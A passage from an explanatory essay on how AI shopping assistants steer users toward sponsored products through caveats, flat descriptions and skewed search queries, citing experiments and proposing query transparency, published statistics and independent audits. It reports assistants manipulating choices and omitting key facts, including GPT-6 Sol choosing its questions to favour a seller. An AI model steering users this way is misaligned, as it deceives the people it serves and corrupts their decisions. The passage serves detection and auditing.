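Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the models added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These habits predicted the choice more strongly than praise for the sponsored books did, although this is a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. Participants could at least read the flat descriptions, whereas a user whose assistant never searched for Larkcast's features might find nothing about them in the answer. That omission would probably be harder to notice, though no one has tested this.

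Complaints would not be a reliable warning either. Participants could exchange the book they chose for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. People who had used an assistant were also more satisfied than those who had used the search page. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most of those who had decided to keep their book did not change their minds.

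The results may not carry over to expensive purchases or to people who use the same assistant for months. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere on the web, which removed one way people might discover a bias. The sponsored books were selected at random, so participants who chose one did not necessarily end up with a worse book.

### Making biased wording easier to find

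Showing users the queries would take little work, since the software already produces them. A user who sees "best webinar software 2026" can reply that they need to know about screen sharing. But the user has to read the query and realise what is missing, and in some settings the assistant sends about a dozen queries per answer.

Salvi and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution, because its labels and warning together doubled the detection score but lowered the share of sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was designed to detect differences of about 10 points, and its results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12, so labels may help more than the headline result suggests. Users who can see a query can also ask for a different search.

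An assistant could also state which of the user's questions it had failed to settle, for example "I could not confirm whether Larkcast can share a screen". A user who sees only a list of queries has to work out what is missing.

Companies could also publish statistics on their queries. The overall share of commercial queries would be nearly useless, because it depends on how many users are shopping. A better table would show how often informational messages led to commercial queries, and how often the assistant added a brand. It would separate plans with ads from plans without them, and give figures from before and after each change to the harness instructions. The company should also publish the sensitivity and specificity of its labels, so that readers can correct the shares:

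true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If labels are 85% accurate, correcting for their errors raises an observed share of 57% to 60%. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's figures, and a published target might encourage cosmetic changes. For example, an operator could lower its share of commercial queries by removing "best" from those that still brought up the same sellers' pages.

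Independent audits would address both problems if they kept the user's intent fixed and counted the deciding facts that each search settled. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of assistants' instructions and behaviour, and suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial objectives. *TourMart* argues that existing rules leave a gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, prohibits interface designs that distort people's choices, but does not specify how to test for this. The paper proposes that audits produce a figure for compliance reports, such as the number of extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. An audit of queries could similarly report how many commercial queries a change added, and how many fewer deciding facts the searches settled, per 100 messages.

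Some existing settings would help auditors. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to stored results, which should reduce differences caused by changes on the web between runs. Microsoft offers a search mode without reasoning for OpenAI models on its own cloud service. In this mode, the model forwards the user's query directly to the search tool. Auditors could use this as a baseline without rewording, but not as a standard for good searching, because a long message can make a poor query.

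Auditors also need to rule out ordinary malfunctions. Before measuring steering, *TourMart* checks the model that writes the sales messages, and it found that one model exposed internal product codes in more than 80% of its messages. An auditor of queries would similarly have to separate failed searches and garbled queries from bias toward sellers.

The main obstacle for outside auditors is access. They can run tests through the programming interfaces, but the results can differ a lot from those in the apps, as Jiang and colleagues found when they compared the pages behind ChatGPT's answers in the two. Queries can also contain personal details from users' conversations, so a company cannot simply publish its logs. An auditor working inside the company could examine the logs without releasing them and could also read the harness instructions.

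Besides naming the fact they need, users can already ask for a link to the page that confirms it. This may require an extra search, but it works whether training, instructions or chance made the first query poor. Users who do not know which facts matter can ask the assistant what would change its recommendation. That is less reliable, because an assistant that favours a seller can also choose its questions to suit the seller, as GPT-6 Sol did when Li instructed it to.
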